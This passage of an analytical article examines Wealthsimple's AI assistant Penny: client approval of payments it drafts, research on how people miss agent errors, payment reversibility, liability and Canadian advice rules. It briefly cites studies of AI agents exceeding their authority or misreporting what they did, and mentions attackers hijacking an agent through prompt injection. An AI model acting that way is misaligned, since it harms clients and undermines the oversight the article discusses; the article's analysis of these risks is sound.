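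Using conversations to train AI is harder to judge. Under PIPEDA, a company can't make a service conditional on consent to uses of personal information beyond what its stated and legitimate purposes require. Wealthsimple could argue that improving an assistant is part of providing one, but a client could reply that Penny can pay the rent without learning from the conversation. Wealthsimple also treats handing over information as consent to everything in its policy, whereas PIPEDA generally calls for express consent when information is sensitive, as financial details usually are. The company's legal position would be stronger if it clearly asked clients for consent to this use when they first open Penny.

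Quebec has stricter rules. A company must assess the privacy risks before sending personal information outside the province, and must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. A payment that the client approves would not normally count as such a decision, but a fraud system's automatic block on the payment might.

If a breach creates a real risk of significant harm, PIPEDA also requires the company to report it to the federal privacy commissioner and notify the people affected.

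### The 2025 data breach

Wealthsimple had a data breach about 14 months before it announced Penny. In a statement dated 5 September 2025, which Global News quotes, the company said it had detected the breach on 30 August and contained it within a few hours. Someone had compromised a software package written by a "trusted third party" and used it to reach personal data belonging to less than 1 per cent of clients. Wealthsimple said nobody had accessed or stolen any funds.

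Wealthsimple told BetaKit that the breach affected "significantly fewer" than 1 per cent of its three million clients, or fewer than 30,000. BetaKit's *SINs among customer data accessed in Wealthsimple security breach* lists the information involved: contact details, government IDs, account numbers, IP addresses, dates of birth and social insurance numbers, which Canadians use for work and taxes. The intruders did not get passwords. Wealthsimple emailed all affected clients by 5 September and notified privacy and financial regulators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wealthsimple Confirms Data Breach After Supply Chain Attack*.

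The breach is relevant to Penny even though nothing in these accounts connects it with an AI assistant or prompt injection. Keeping an assistant off the internet does not secure the suppliers' software that the rest of the platform runs on, and stored conversations would give an intruder more data to steal. Wealthsimple offered the affected clients two years of free credit monitoring, but a fraudster can use a stolen date of birth for much longer than that.

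## What the client's approval can catch

Wealthsimple's main safeguard is client approval, which Penny needs to complete any action, including those that move no money. Approval can stop unauthorized payments, but how well it stops mistakes depends on how carefully clients check what they approve. Studies suggest that people supervising AI agents miss many mistakes.

### Wealthsimple's argument for the rule

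Deutsch ruled out "autonomous action" and told Chouiekh that the client stays "in the driver's seat". If most of the effort is in preparing a transaction, as she argues, an assistant that does everything up to the final tap saves the client nearly all the work. Letting it make that tap too would save another second or two and remove the client's last chance to object.

She is probably right about the effort, but filling in a form is also a way of checking it. Someone who types $920 has to think about the number, and someone who scrolls through their contacts for Maya may notice that there are two Mayas. When software fills in the form, the client has to check it as a separate task, which is easy to skip.

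This problem predates language models. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers studied automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for information themselves. They found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually right.

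### Errors the screen shows and errors it doesn't

Wealthsimple does not appear to have published a description of Penny's approval screen. If the screen shows the usual payment details, the client can spot a wrong payee or amount, because they know whom they meant to pay and often how much.

People can still overlook an error in the transaction details they are asked to confirm. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied banks that ask customers to confirm each transaction through a separate channel, such as a text message. iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* describes the experiment. Participants played customers of a simulated bank, which texted them the payee's account number and a code to copy from their phone to confirm the payment. In some payments, the researchers had changed the account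 number, as a hacker might. The simulated attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time when they changed at least five digits, and 61 per cent of the time when they changed only one.

Names are easier to recognize than account numbers, so Penny's clients should spot a wrong recipient more often than a wrong account number when they're paying someone they know. But two email addresses can differ by a single letter, which is easy to miss.

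Other errors leave every field on the screen looking right. For example, the client in the previous section has $3,000 of RRSP room left, but the assistant calculates $7,000. The screen would show a $7,000 contribution to the correct account. The client asked for the maximum and doesn't know what it is, so they have nothing to compare the figure with.

A poor choice of account can be just as hard to see. The screen may name the chequing account without showing that the payment would leave too little for Friday's mortgage. It may also leave out a better alternative. A client who moves $2,000 into savings while owing $2,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent keeps paying about $33 a month in interest, which a screen that describes only the transfer would not show.

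Penny is supposed to set up recurring investments, where an error in the amount costs more because it repeats. If one approval covers a year of monthly contributions, a plan set $100 a month too high invests $1,200 too much over the year. Under Wealthsimple's rule, changing the plan should require a new approval, but the company has not said whether each contribution does.

Some evidence suggests that serious failures tend to be hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, such as exceeding the agent's authority or misreporting what it had done. They then showed scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The researchers did not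 test whether participants could actually spot the failures. Participants who had never experienced a given failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had, so some of the difficulty may come from not knowing what to look for.

### How well people check an agent's work

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to Penny's situation. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions belonged to the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it.

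The agent asked 34 of the participants to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, or 32 per cent excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless and which nearly everyone allowed. The task didn't call for a $25 airport lounge pass or $12 of travel insurance, but about a third of participants approved each. They also refused about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. They took about eight seconds over each decision.

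No real money was at stake in the study, and some participants may just have liked the idea of a lounge. Penny should also be preparing mostly what clients ask for. The study is therefore better evidence of how readily people agree to a plausible suggestion than of how often they would miss a wrong amount.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people find mistakes in code written by an AI agent. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such errors (39 per cent).

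Participants often didn't know that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A client's confidence that they checked a payment properly may be just as unreliable.

Seeing an obvious error seemed to help participants with a hidden one, but only briefly. They solved the task with the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern would be a problem for a payment assistant, since a client would normally see many correct drafts between two wrong ones.

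Checking code is harder than checking a payee, but programming knowledge helped. Beginners caught 17 per cent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. By analogy, a client who understands RRSP rules should be better at checking an RRSP plan than one who uses Penny every day but doesn't know the rules.

Everyday tasks with numbers can also go wrong even when a person supervises the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work with a web-browsing agent. In one task, participants had to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if it visited four times a year. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

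*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out. The six simulated daily tasks included credit card payments and flight bookings. People who took part in the planning or the execution could repair weak plans and fix errors, which improved the results. But taking part did not teach them when to trust the agent, perhaps because a wrong plan could look convincing. It also took considerable mental effort, and in some tasks it made the plan worse.

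### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many things start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review covering five commercial agents, warns that constant requests make users more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much.

Some users stop reviewing the actions they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. The reports can't show how common either problem is among users who had no incident.

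Penny's clients should have less of this kind of fatigue, because few people make hundreds of payments in a day. They also can't switch approval off under the rule as announced. Complacency is the greater danger, because a client who has seen twenty correct drafts in a row has good reason to stop reading them.

Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan let 35 other participants set rules in advance for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The number of approval prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even with "never" rules blocking some actions, 60 per cent of the unrequested ones went through, compared with 40 per cent when people decided on every action. Yan assigned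 some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How many errors would get through

No figures have been published for Penny, so the rates in this example are assumptions. If 1 in 200 of the transactions Penny prepares is wrong and clients catch 70 per cent of those errors, then 0.15 per cent of all prepared transactions (0.5 per cent × 30 per cent) go through wrong.

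At these rates, a client who makes 20 transactions a month would send a wrong one about every 33 months. A million such clients would make 20 million transactions a month. About 100,000 would start out wrong, and 30,000 of those would go through.

The table shows how that monthly total changes with the two assumed rates.

| Wrong drafts | Clients catch 40% | Clients catch 70% | Clients catch 90% |
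|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 240,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

The 40 per cent column is close to the catch rate Dissanayake and colleagues found for hidden errors in code. Clients might also check less as errors become rarer. A client with 20 transactions a month sees a wrong draft about every ten months at 1 error in 200, but only about every four years at 1 in 1,000. If better software cut the error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 but the catch rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent, the errors getting through each month would fall from 30,000 to 12,000. If the catch rate stayed at 70 per cent, they would fall to 6,000.

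A single catch rate also doesn't show the difference between kinds of error. Suppose half of the 100,000 wrong drafts have a wrong payee or amount, and clients catch 90 per cent of them. The other half have a problem that the screen doesn't reveal, and clients catch 10 per cent of those. Then 5,000 of the visible errors and 45,000 of the hidden ones would go through. If clients checked names and amounts more carefully, they would prevent few of those 45,000. To reduce them, Wealthsimple would have to improve the drafts or show the missing information on the screen.

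The calculation leaves out the mistakes people make when they fill in payments themselves. Penny could let thousands of errors through and still be an improvement. Wealthsimple could find out by comparing how often clients cancel or correct the payments Penny fills in with how often they do so for the ones they fill in themselves.

### Screens that help people check

A good approval screen would highlight anything unusual. If the client normally sends Maya $920 and the draft has $1,840, the screen could show the usual amount beside the new one. It could also mark a payee the client has never paid, or an email address that has changed since the last payment. This adds a little reading, but if the screen highlights something on every payment, clients will learn to ignore the highlights.

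The app could show its assumptions to help clients catch errors that an ordinary screen doesn't reveal. An RRSP draft, for example, might note that the $7,000 limit counts only contributions made at Wealthsimple. The evidence for this approach is discouraging, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants using it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old screen. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and a short note about one tax limit may work better than a long list.

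The client also needs an easy way to respond to a problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval screens that let the user approve, edit or reject. An edit button lets a client correct a wrong amount without starting again, although the app then has to repeat its checks on the new figure.

Buttons that let people cancel or delay a payment can matter more than warnings. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested versions of a bank app on British adults, 8,958 of whom completed the experiment. Each considered three payments, one of them fraudulent: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax bill. Warnings about losing money and similar messages reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18 per cent, but the effect had faded by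 the third payment. Warnings shown only on risky payments, combined with prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank, reduced the share by 81 per cent.

Real clients would probably benefit less than the participants did. One payment in three was fraudulent in the experiment, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, whereas most people go months without seeing a fraudulent request. But a "send later" button barely inconveniences clients, because those who are sure can ignore it. Warnings limited to risky payments depend on software that judges risk well, and each false alarm interrupts a legitimate payment.

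A compulsory delay for new payees is stricter. The app could hold a first payment for a few hours and then remind the client who it is for, which would give someone under pressure from a fraudster time to ask a friend. The delay would hurt anyone who needs to pay someone new quickly, such as a tenant who will lose a flat unless the deposit arrives that day. It would also do little if the client never looks at the payment again.

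For large sums, the app could ask the client to type the amount from the invoice before it shows the draft. Designs that make people think before they see the software's answer are called cognitive forcing functions. They give the client back some of the work that Penny is supposed to remove, so it would make sense to use them only for payments above a limit. A $1,000 limit would exempt a draft for Maya's $920 but not the one for $1,840. A face scan or a passkey is quicker, but it only confirms who approved the payment, not that they read it.

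Most of these measures add friction, but Brett Huneycutt, Wealthsimple's co-founder and chief product officer, said in the company's press release that its new products, which include the faster mobile trades, help "take friction and fear out of money". Extra checks would therefore have to be rare enough that clients don't resent them.

### When a tap is enough

For a small payment to someone the client pays often, ordinary approval is probably enough. The client knows the right payee and roughly the right amount, so they can spot the likely errors. If they miss one, the loss is small and a friend will usually send the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people judge permission requests partly by whether they can undo the action.

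If 0.15 per cent of payments go through wrong and the client loses the whole amount each time, the expected loss on a $15 payment is a little over two cents. Five more seconds of checking would cost about three and a half cents for a client who values their time at $25 an hour, so the check would not be worth it even if it caught every remaining error. On a $10,000 payment the expected loss is $15, so the same check would be well worth the time.

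*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them, then approve the low-risk ones automatically and leave the rest to a person. Wealthsimple's rule is more cautious, since even a $5 e-Transfer needs the client's approval. That seems sensible for a new product, because approving takes only a tap and Wealthsimple doesn't yet know how often Penny will be wrong for ordinary clients.

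The app would need to define "familiar" carefully, though. Forged invoices often use the name of a business the client already pays, with new payment details. If the app matched payees by name alone, that payment would get the lightest check. The app should also compare the email address or account number, and treat a payee as new if either has changed.

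## What happens to the money after approval

After a client approves a payment, their chance of getting the money back depends largely on how it is sent. Chouiekh reports that Penny can prepare e-Transfers and wire transfers. Wealthsimple has not confirmed that Penny will use two newer methods: Wealthsimple Pay, which moves money instantly between clients, and the Real-Time Rail, Canada's new payment system.

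| Route | Speed | Limit | Can the sender get it back? | Does Penny use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Transfer | Usually immediate | $5,000 a day as standard, more for some accounts | Yes, until the recipient deposits it | Yes |
| Wire transfer | Usually a day or less within Canada, longer abroad | Not in the chequing agreement | Usually only if the recipient agrees | Yes |
| Wealthsimple Pay | Immediate | $100,000 | Only if Wealthsimple decides to reverse it | Not confirmed |
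| Real-Time Rail | About a minute | Not announced for clients | Only if the recipient's institution agrees | Not confirmed; client features due in 2027 |

Wealthsimple can still stop an approved payment that hasn't gone out. Its chequing agreement lets it hold a transaction it considers risky or cancel one that is outstanding, but the company doesn't promise to catch problems this way.

### e-Transfers and wires

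An e-Transfer usually reaches the recipient as an email or text message, and the money moves when they accept it. They have to answer a security question unless they have registered for Autodeposit, which puts the money straight into their account.

Under Wealthsimple's *Interac e-Transfer Terms and Conditions*, the sender can cancel a transfer until the recipient deposits the money or gives directions for depositing it. If nobody claims the transfer within 30 days, the money goes back to the sender. So if Penny picks the wrong email address and the person who receives the transfer can't answer the security question, the client can cancel or wait for the money to come back. If that person has Autodeposit, the money may be deposited before the client can cancel.

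Wealthsimple lists its standard sending limits as $5,000 in 24 hours, $10,000 in seven days and $30,000 in 30 days. iPhone in Canada's *Wealthsimple Now Offers $25,000 Daily Interac e-Transfers* (2026) reports a limit of $25,000 a day. The higher limit may apply only to certain accounts, since moneyGenius, a comparison site, lists a $5,000 limit with higher limits for eligible accounts.

A sender can't cancel a wire once the money has left. The sender's institution can ask the receiving institution to return it, but that normally requires the recipient's consent. Someone who wires a house deposit to the wrong account may therefore need a stranger to agree to give it back.

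Wealthsimple also offers transfers abroad through Wise, a money transfer company. The app shows the exchange rate, fees and estimated arrival time before the client sends money, according to iPhone in Canada's *Wealthsimple and Wise Bring Cheaper International Money Transfers to Canadians* (2025). Wealthsimple has not said whether Penny can prepare these transfers. A wire that Penny prepares would be easier to check if the screen showed the same details.

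### Wealthsimple Pay

Wealthsimple Pay has a $100,000 limit, compared with the $3,000 that many banks allow per e-Transfer. The sender and recipient must both be Wealthsimple clients, so the money stays within the company.

Wealthsimple's chequing agreement allows the company to reverse a transfer between clients if it decides that the transfer was fraudulent, unauthorized or sent to the wrong person. If the recipient has already spent the money, they may owe Wealthsimple the full amount, and the company can take it from their other accounts. The agreement predates Wealthsimple Pay, but its wording seems broad enough to cover it.

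Clients can't count on a reversal, though. Under the agreement, the decision is at Wealthsimple's "sole discretion", and senders may lose their money to fraud "with no recourse". Clients are also supposed to send money this way only to people they know and trust.

### The Real-Time Rail

Payments Canada, which runs the country's main payment systems, launched the Real-Time Rail on 9 November 2026, four days after Wealthsimple announced Penny. Financial institutions can use it at any hour to exchange and confirm payment instructions (clearing) and to move the money between them (settlement).

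Wealthsimple was one of eight participants when Canada's Real-Time Rail launched. *Wealthsimple Joins Canada’s Real-Time Rail as Instant Payments Go Live* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the company is testing the system and plans to offer clients instant payments to other institutions in 2027. Few institutions can receive these payments for now. *Canada’s long-awaited Real-Time Rail payments system launches without Big Six banks* (Riehl, 2026) reports that none of the six largest banks joined the first phase, and that the chief executive of Koho, another participant, had called a launch without them largely performative. Payments Canada expects the system to be available to more than nine in ten Canadians within a year.

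In its consultation, Payments Canada proposed that institutions settle each payment within 10 seconds and make the money available within another 60 seconds, according to Vixio's *Canada's Real-Time Payment System Moves A Step Closer With New Consultation*. After that, the payment is final except in the cases listed in Payments Canada's *RTR Rule 7* (2026), in force since August: a processing error, a mistake by the payer, an unauthorized payment, a payment the payer authorized because of fraud, the recipient's death, and a law or court order.

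An exception allows the recipient's institution to return the money but usually doesn't require it to. Wealthsimple may send one return request, within 60 days of the payment. The other institution then has 10 days to accept, refuse or ask for more time, up to 30 days from the request. Suppose a client pays the wrong person on 1 March, notices on 10 March, and Wealthsimple sends the request that day. If the other institution hasn't answered by 9 April, its silence counts as a refusal under the rule. It may also refuse if the recipient said no, didn't reply or has spent the money.

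The rule gives little protection against duplicate payments. An institution must send the money back if it notices a duplicate payment message before crediting the recipient, but only if both messages carry the same reference number. If an assistant prepared a payment twice and the client approved both, the payments would presumably have different numbers and both would go through.

The Real-Time Rail could eventually affect Penny's payments even if Wealthsimple never connects Penny to it directly. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Interac plans to clear and settle e-Transfers over the rail.

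### Why speed makes mistakes costlier

People miss many errors when they approve an AI system's work. A delay between approval and final payment gives the client a second chance to notice a mistake.

In a hypothetical case, 100 clients each send $920 to the wrong person. Forty notice within an hour, and 30 of them cancel before the recipient has deposited the money, saving $27,600 of the $92,000 sent. If every payment became final within a minute, they would save almost nothing unless the recipients or their institutions cooperated. The same is true of any mistake that people notice only after a few minutes.

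Higher payment limits add to the risk. If Penny misplaced a decimal point and turned $920 into $92,000, the standard e-Transfer limit would stop the payment, but Wealthsimple Pay would allow it if the account held enough money.

Final payment benefits the recipient, who can safely hand over a car or start work once the money arrives. Payments Canada's *Canada launches the Real-Time Rail* (2026) cites the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, which estimates up to $14.5 billion in cost savings over the next decade.

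### The company and the law behind the account

Wealthsimple Payments Inc., which is not a bank, provides Wealthsimple's chequing accounts. The Wealthsimple agreement describes the company as a registered money services business and a payment service provider registered with the Bank of Canada. Its affiliate Wealthsimple Investments Inc. handles e-Transfers, wires and bill payments as its agent.

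The consumer protections in the federal Bank Act therefore don't cover these accounts. The accounts fall under the Retail Payment Activities Act, which took full effect in September 2025. It requires payment companies to manage operational risks and safeguard clients' money, but it has no rule on who pays when a transfer goes to the wrong person. For most losses, the client has to rely on the contract.

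Under that contract, Wealthsimple accepts liability only for direct losses from its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It excludes losses from unauthorized transactions, even when the client kept their password safe, and losses from mistakes in its services. A court might not enforce all of these terms. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act bars merchants from excluding liability for their own acts, and courts elsewhere in Canada can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms.

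Recent reforms have focused more on opening up the payment system and preventing fraud than on refunds. *Expanded access to critical payment infrastructure will drive competition and growth* (2025) describes changes to the Canadian Payments Act that let more kinds of company join Payments Canada. In October 2025, the federal government also announced plans to require banks to have policies for detecting and preventing fraud against their customers. Those plans did not cover payment companies or include a general right to a refund.

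The Real-Time Rail's rules require each participant to have a policy on when it will reimburse a payer, tell its clients about that policy, and belong to an outside complaints body. But the rules let each participant decide what reimbursement to promise.

### If a thief uses the account

The Wealthsimple Account Guarantee is much more generous than the chequing agreement and overrides it where the two conflict. Under the guarantee, Wealthsimple promises to refund all direct losses from unauthorized transactions in personal accounts, including chequing accounts but not credit cards.

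The main condition is that the client uses passkeys on all their devices. A passkey is a login stored on the device, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN instead of typing a password. The client must also report suspicious activity immediately, and no later than ten days after receiving the statement that shows it. They lose the protection if they share their login details, let someone control their screen or are careless with security.

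A client who has passkeys on a phone but still types a password on an old tablet could therefore lose the guarantee. The chequing agreement would then apply, and under it the client bears the loss. Even a client who meets every condition gets no refund for indirect losses, such as a late fee on a bounced rent payment.

It should make no difference whether the thief filled in the payment or had Penny do it. The client approved nothing in either case.

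RBC, Canada's largest bank, has a similar guarantee for online and mobile banking, but the part quoted on its website doesn't mention passkeys. RBC covers customers who can show they were victims of fraud or theft, or that someone coerced them "by trickery, force or intimidation". It excludes customers who shared a password.

RBC's guarantee is broader in that it also covers losses from the bank's own negligence and from failures or errors in its systems. Wealthsimple defines an unauthorized transaction as one where the client was a victim of fraud or theft. If a software fault sent a payment the client had never approved, RBC's wording would cover it, but Wealthsimple's appears not to. The client would have to argue that the fault amounted to gross negligence, or hope Wealthsimple paid anyway. It probably would in such a clear case, if only to protect its reputation.

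### If the client approves a payment the assistant got wrong

Suppose Penny enters $1,840 for Maya instead of $920 and the client approves it. The Account Guarantee doesn't apply, because it excludes any transaction the client carried out or authorized. The chequing agreement also excludes losses from errors in the service, so under these terms the client bears the loss.

RBC's guarantee would probably give the same result if RBC offered an assistant like Penny. The assistant's error might count as a fault in the bank's system, but RBC excludes transactions that the customer authorized "in any way", and that exclusion overrides the promises above it.

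No Canadian court or regulator appears to have decided who bears the loss when a client approves a payment that a financial company's AI assistant filled in wrongly. The closest Canadian decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot incorrectly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about $650 in damages.

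A Penny client could use the same reasoning, since the assistant is part of Wealthsimple's service. The argument would be strongest for hidden errors. A client who contributes too much to an RRSP because Penny gave the wrong limit has relied on the company's information, as the airline's customer did. The argument is weaker for the payment to Maya, because the client knew the right amount and the screen presumably showed the wrong one. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind the courts, and Wealthsimple could point to its terms, including its warning that clients should verify what its AI services tell them.

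Under Rule 7 of the Real-Time Rail, an error caused by the payer is an end-user error, while one caused by an institution is a processing error. A sending institution that causes a processing error must correct it promptly and may reimburse the payer where appropriate. A wrong amount from Penny fits both descriptions, because Wealthsimple's software entered it and the client approved it, and Rule 7 doesn't mention AI assistants. Wealthsimple could settle the matter for its own clients by promising to treat such mistakes as its own when the conversation shows that the client asked for something else. It stores these conversations, so it would often have the evidence.

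Whoever is at fault, the client can ask the recipient to return the money. Canadian law generally requires people to give back money they received by mistake, although someone who spent it in good faith may have a defence. Rule 7 doesn't affect the client's right to recover the money, which is most useful when the recipient is easy to find and the sum is worth a lawsuit.

### If the client approves a payment to a fraudster

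If a forged invoice leads a client to approve a payment to a criminal, Wealthsimple's guarantee excludes the loss because the client authorized the payment. The e-Transfer terms also require clients to settle disputes over goods, services and debts directly with the recipient, which doesn't help if the recipient is a fraudster.

RBC's guarantee promises to cover "trickery" but then excludes any transaction the customer consented to or authorized. The promise therefore seems to protect a customer who was tricked into giving a criminal access to the account, provided they didn't reveal a password. A customer who was tricked into sending the money themselves would probably get nothing.

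Clients have the best chance of recovering the money if they report the fraud within minutes. Wealthsimple may be able to freeze the money if the fraudster is also a client, and an e-Transfer may not have been deposited yet. Fraud is a recognized reason to request a return on the Real-Time Rail, but the fraudster's institution can refuse if the account is empty.

Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required payment companies to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives the companies a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, though it can also delay payments for honest customers. In Canada, a victim's refund depends much more on their institution's goodwill.

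### What insurance covers

The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (CDIC) protects deposits when a member institution fails. Wealthsimple places chequing clients' money in trust with member institutions and says CDIC insures eligible balances up to $100,000 per client at each institution, in each deposit category. The Canadian Investor Protection Fund (CIPF) covers property that is missing when an investment dealer becomes insolvent.

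Neither CDIC nor CIPF covers a mistaken or fraudulent transfer. If a client sends $5,000 to the wrong person, no institution has failed, and the money isn't missing from the dealer's records, because it left on the client's instruction. CIPF also doesn't cover the loss if Penny prepares an order for the wrong stock, the client approves it, and the price falls.

### The American dispute over agents

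In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their account without permission, often to $50 if they report a stolen card or password quickly. Canada has no equivalent federal law. Bankers and consumer advocates now have to work out how the US law applies when an AI agent makes the payment.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says that a consumer who gives another person a card or login may be liable if that person makes a payment the consumer didn't intend. If the law treats AI agents the same way, people could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The association represents retail banks, which would otherwise bear many of these losses, but the official commentary on the law's regulations supports its reading. Under the commentary, consumers are liable when someone they trusted with access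 goes beyond what they allowed, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

Consumer advocates' best answer is that giving an agent access for one purpose does not authorize whatever a criminal makes it do. In 2021, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a payment is unauthorized if a thief makes it using login details they tricked the consumer into sharing. By the same logic, a payment should count as unauthorized if an attacker takes over the agent through prompt injection, because the consumer never gave the attacker access. Advocates can add that software companies and banks should bear the cost because they are much better placed than customers to prevent such attacks.

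This argument is strong when an agent is hijacked but weaker when an agent buys the wrong flight, because the consumer chose to give it access and no thief is involved. Congress could write a clearer rule, but the bankers' association thinks immediate changes are unlikely. It suggests that the industry could write its own rules instead, as card networks did when they voluntarily promised customers zero liability for unauthorized purchases.

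Penny falls outside the association's definition of an agentic payment tool because the client authorizes each payment. This approval avoids the question of whether software had permission to pay, but it also makes it hard for clients to deny that they authorized a payment.

Wealthsimple's guarantee has a similar problem to the American one, however. It doesn't cover transactions by a "person acting under any authority" to transact in the account or act for the client, and it doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as a person. A client who gives an outside agent their Wealthsimple password would probably lose the protection anyway, because the guarantee forbids sharing login details with any person or organization.

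## Financial advice and stock trades

If a client tells Penny to buy ten shares of a bank, Wealthsimple is carrying out an order, but if the client asks which bank to buy, a direct answer would be a recommendation, which Canadian rules forbid in a self-directed account. An assistant that answers questions and prepares trades in the same conversation can easily go from carrying out orders to making recommendations.

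### Orders and recommendations

Each province and territory has its own securities regulator. They coordinate their rules through the Canadian Securities Administrators and leave much of the daily oversight of brokers to the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the industry's self-regulatory body. Wealthsimple Investments Inc., which provides Wealthsimple's self-directed accounts, is a CIRO member.

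CIRO calls self-directed accounts "order execution only" accounts. The broker may not recommend buying, selling, holding or exchanging a security, or trading a derivative, and it doesn't have to check whether each trade suits the client. Wealthsimple's *Relationship Disclosure for Self-Directed Accounts* states that the company will not consider a client's finances, knowledge, objectives or risk tolerance when it accepts an order.

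Personal advice carries much heavier duties. Under National Instrument 31-103, the main national rule on how investment firms treat clients, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for judging a recommendation suitable. The adviser must know the client's circumstances and the product, and consider costs, the effect on the rest of the account and a reasonable range of alternatives. The adviser must also put the client's interest first.

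Suppose someone who retires next year wants to put $80,000, most of their savings, into one mining stock. An adviser would have to tell them this is unsuitable and suggest something else, but a self-directed broker can just place the order.

Wealthsimple offers both financial advice and stock trading. Under its *Discretionary Management Agreement* (2026), the company chooses the investments in a managed account based on what it considers suitable for the client's goals. Clients in its higher tiers can also get help from a person. Wealthsimple's *Financial Advice Terms & Conditions* offer Premium clients a goal-setting session and Generation clients a full financial plan.

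A client may have both a managed account and a self-directed one in the same app. Wealthsimple then knows the client's risk tolerance from the managed account, but Penny still couldn't use it to recommend a share for the self-directed account.

### What CIRO changed in 2026

CIRO replaced its 2021 guidance for self-directed brokers on 12 March 2026. The old guidance treated any communication that could influence a specific investment decision as a recommendation, and brokers worried that even a plain fact might count. Under the new test, explained in CIRO's bulletin *New guidance on order execution only account services and activities*, a communication is a recommendation if it endorses a specific investment decision.

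CIRO made the change partly because self-directed investors were getting information from sources other than their brokers. CIRO's *Order Execution Only Project* describes investors turning to online forums, social media and "finfluencers", people who promote investments to their followers. Many were open to getting more research, alerts and education from their brokers.

CIRO's *Guidance on order execution only account services and activities* sets out the full rules. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on how a reasonable client might understand it, even if the broker didn't mean to endorse anything. It can still count if the broker sends it to everyone or says it isn't tailored to anyone. CIRO gives the example of telling all clients that now is a good time to buy a certain security, which a client might well take as a personal recommendation.

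The table applies the guidance to requests a client might make to Penny about a self-directed account. CIRO uses the first question as an example, but the other classifications are inferences from its rules, not rulings on Penny.

| Request | May Penny answer or act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "What is an ETF?" | Yes | General education |
| "How much of my portfolio is in bank shares?" | Yes | A fact about the account |
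| "Which bond funds have the lowest fees?" | Yes, if it searches everything Wealthsimple offers | The client chose an objective criterion |
| "What does a cautious investor usually hold?" | Yes, as a mix of asset types | Naming particular securities would endorse them |
| "What do analysts think of this share?" | Yes, if it makes clear that Wealthsimple doesn't endorse their views | Outside research is allowed |
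| "Buy ten shares of Royal Bank" | Yes, by preparing the order | The client has made the decision |
| "Put my spare $500 into something safe" | Not by choosing the investment | Penny would be making the decision |
| "Should I sell this share?" | Not with a yes or no | Either answer endorses a decision |

Telling a client not to sell is also a recommendation, because the rule covers holding a security as well as buying or selling one. Penny could still give relevant facts, such as that the stock makes up 35 per cent of the client's account, has fallen 12 per cent since they bought it, and would produce a capital loss if they sold. But the choice of facts can steer the client. If Penny gives three reasons to sell and none to hold, the client could easily take that as a recommendation to sell.

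### Where a conversation gets difficult

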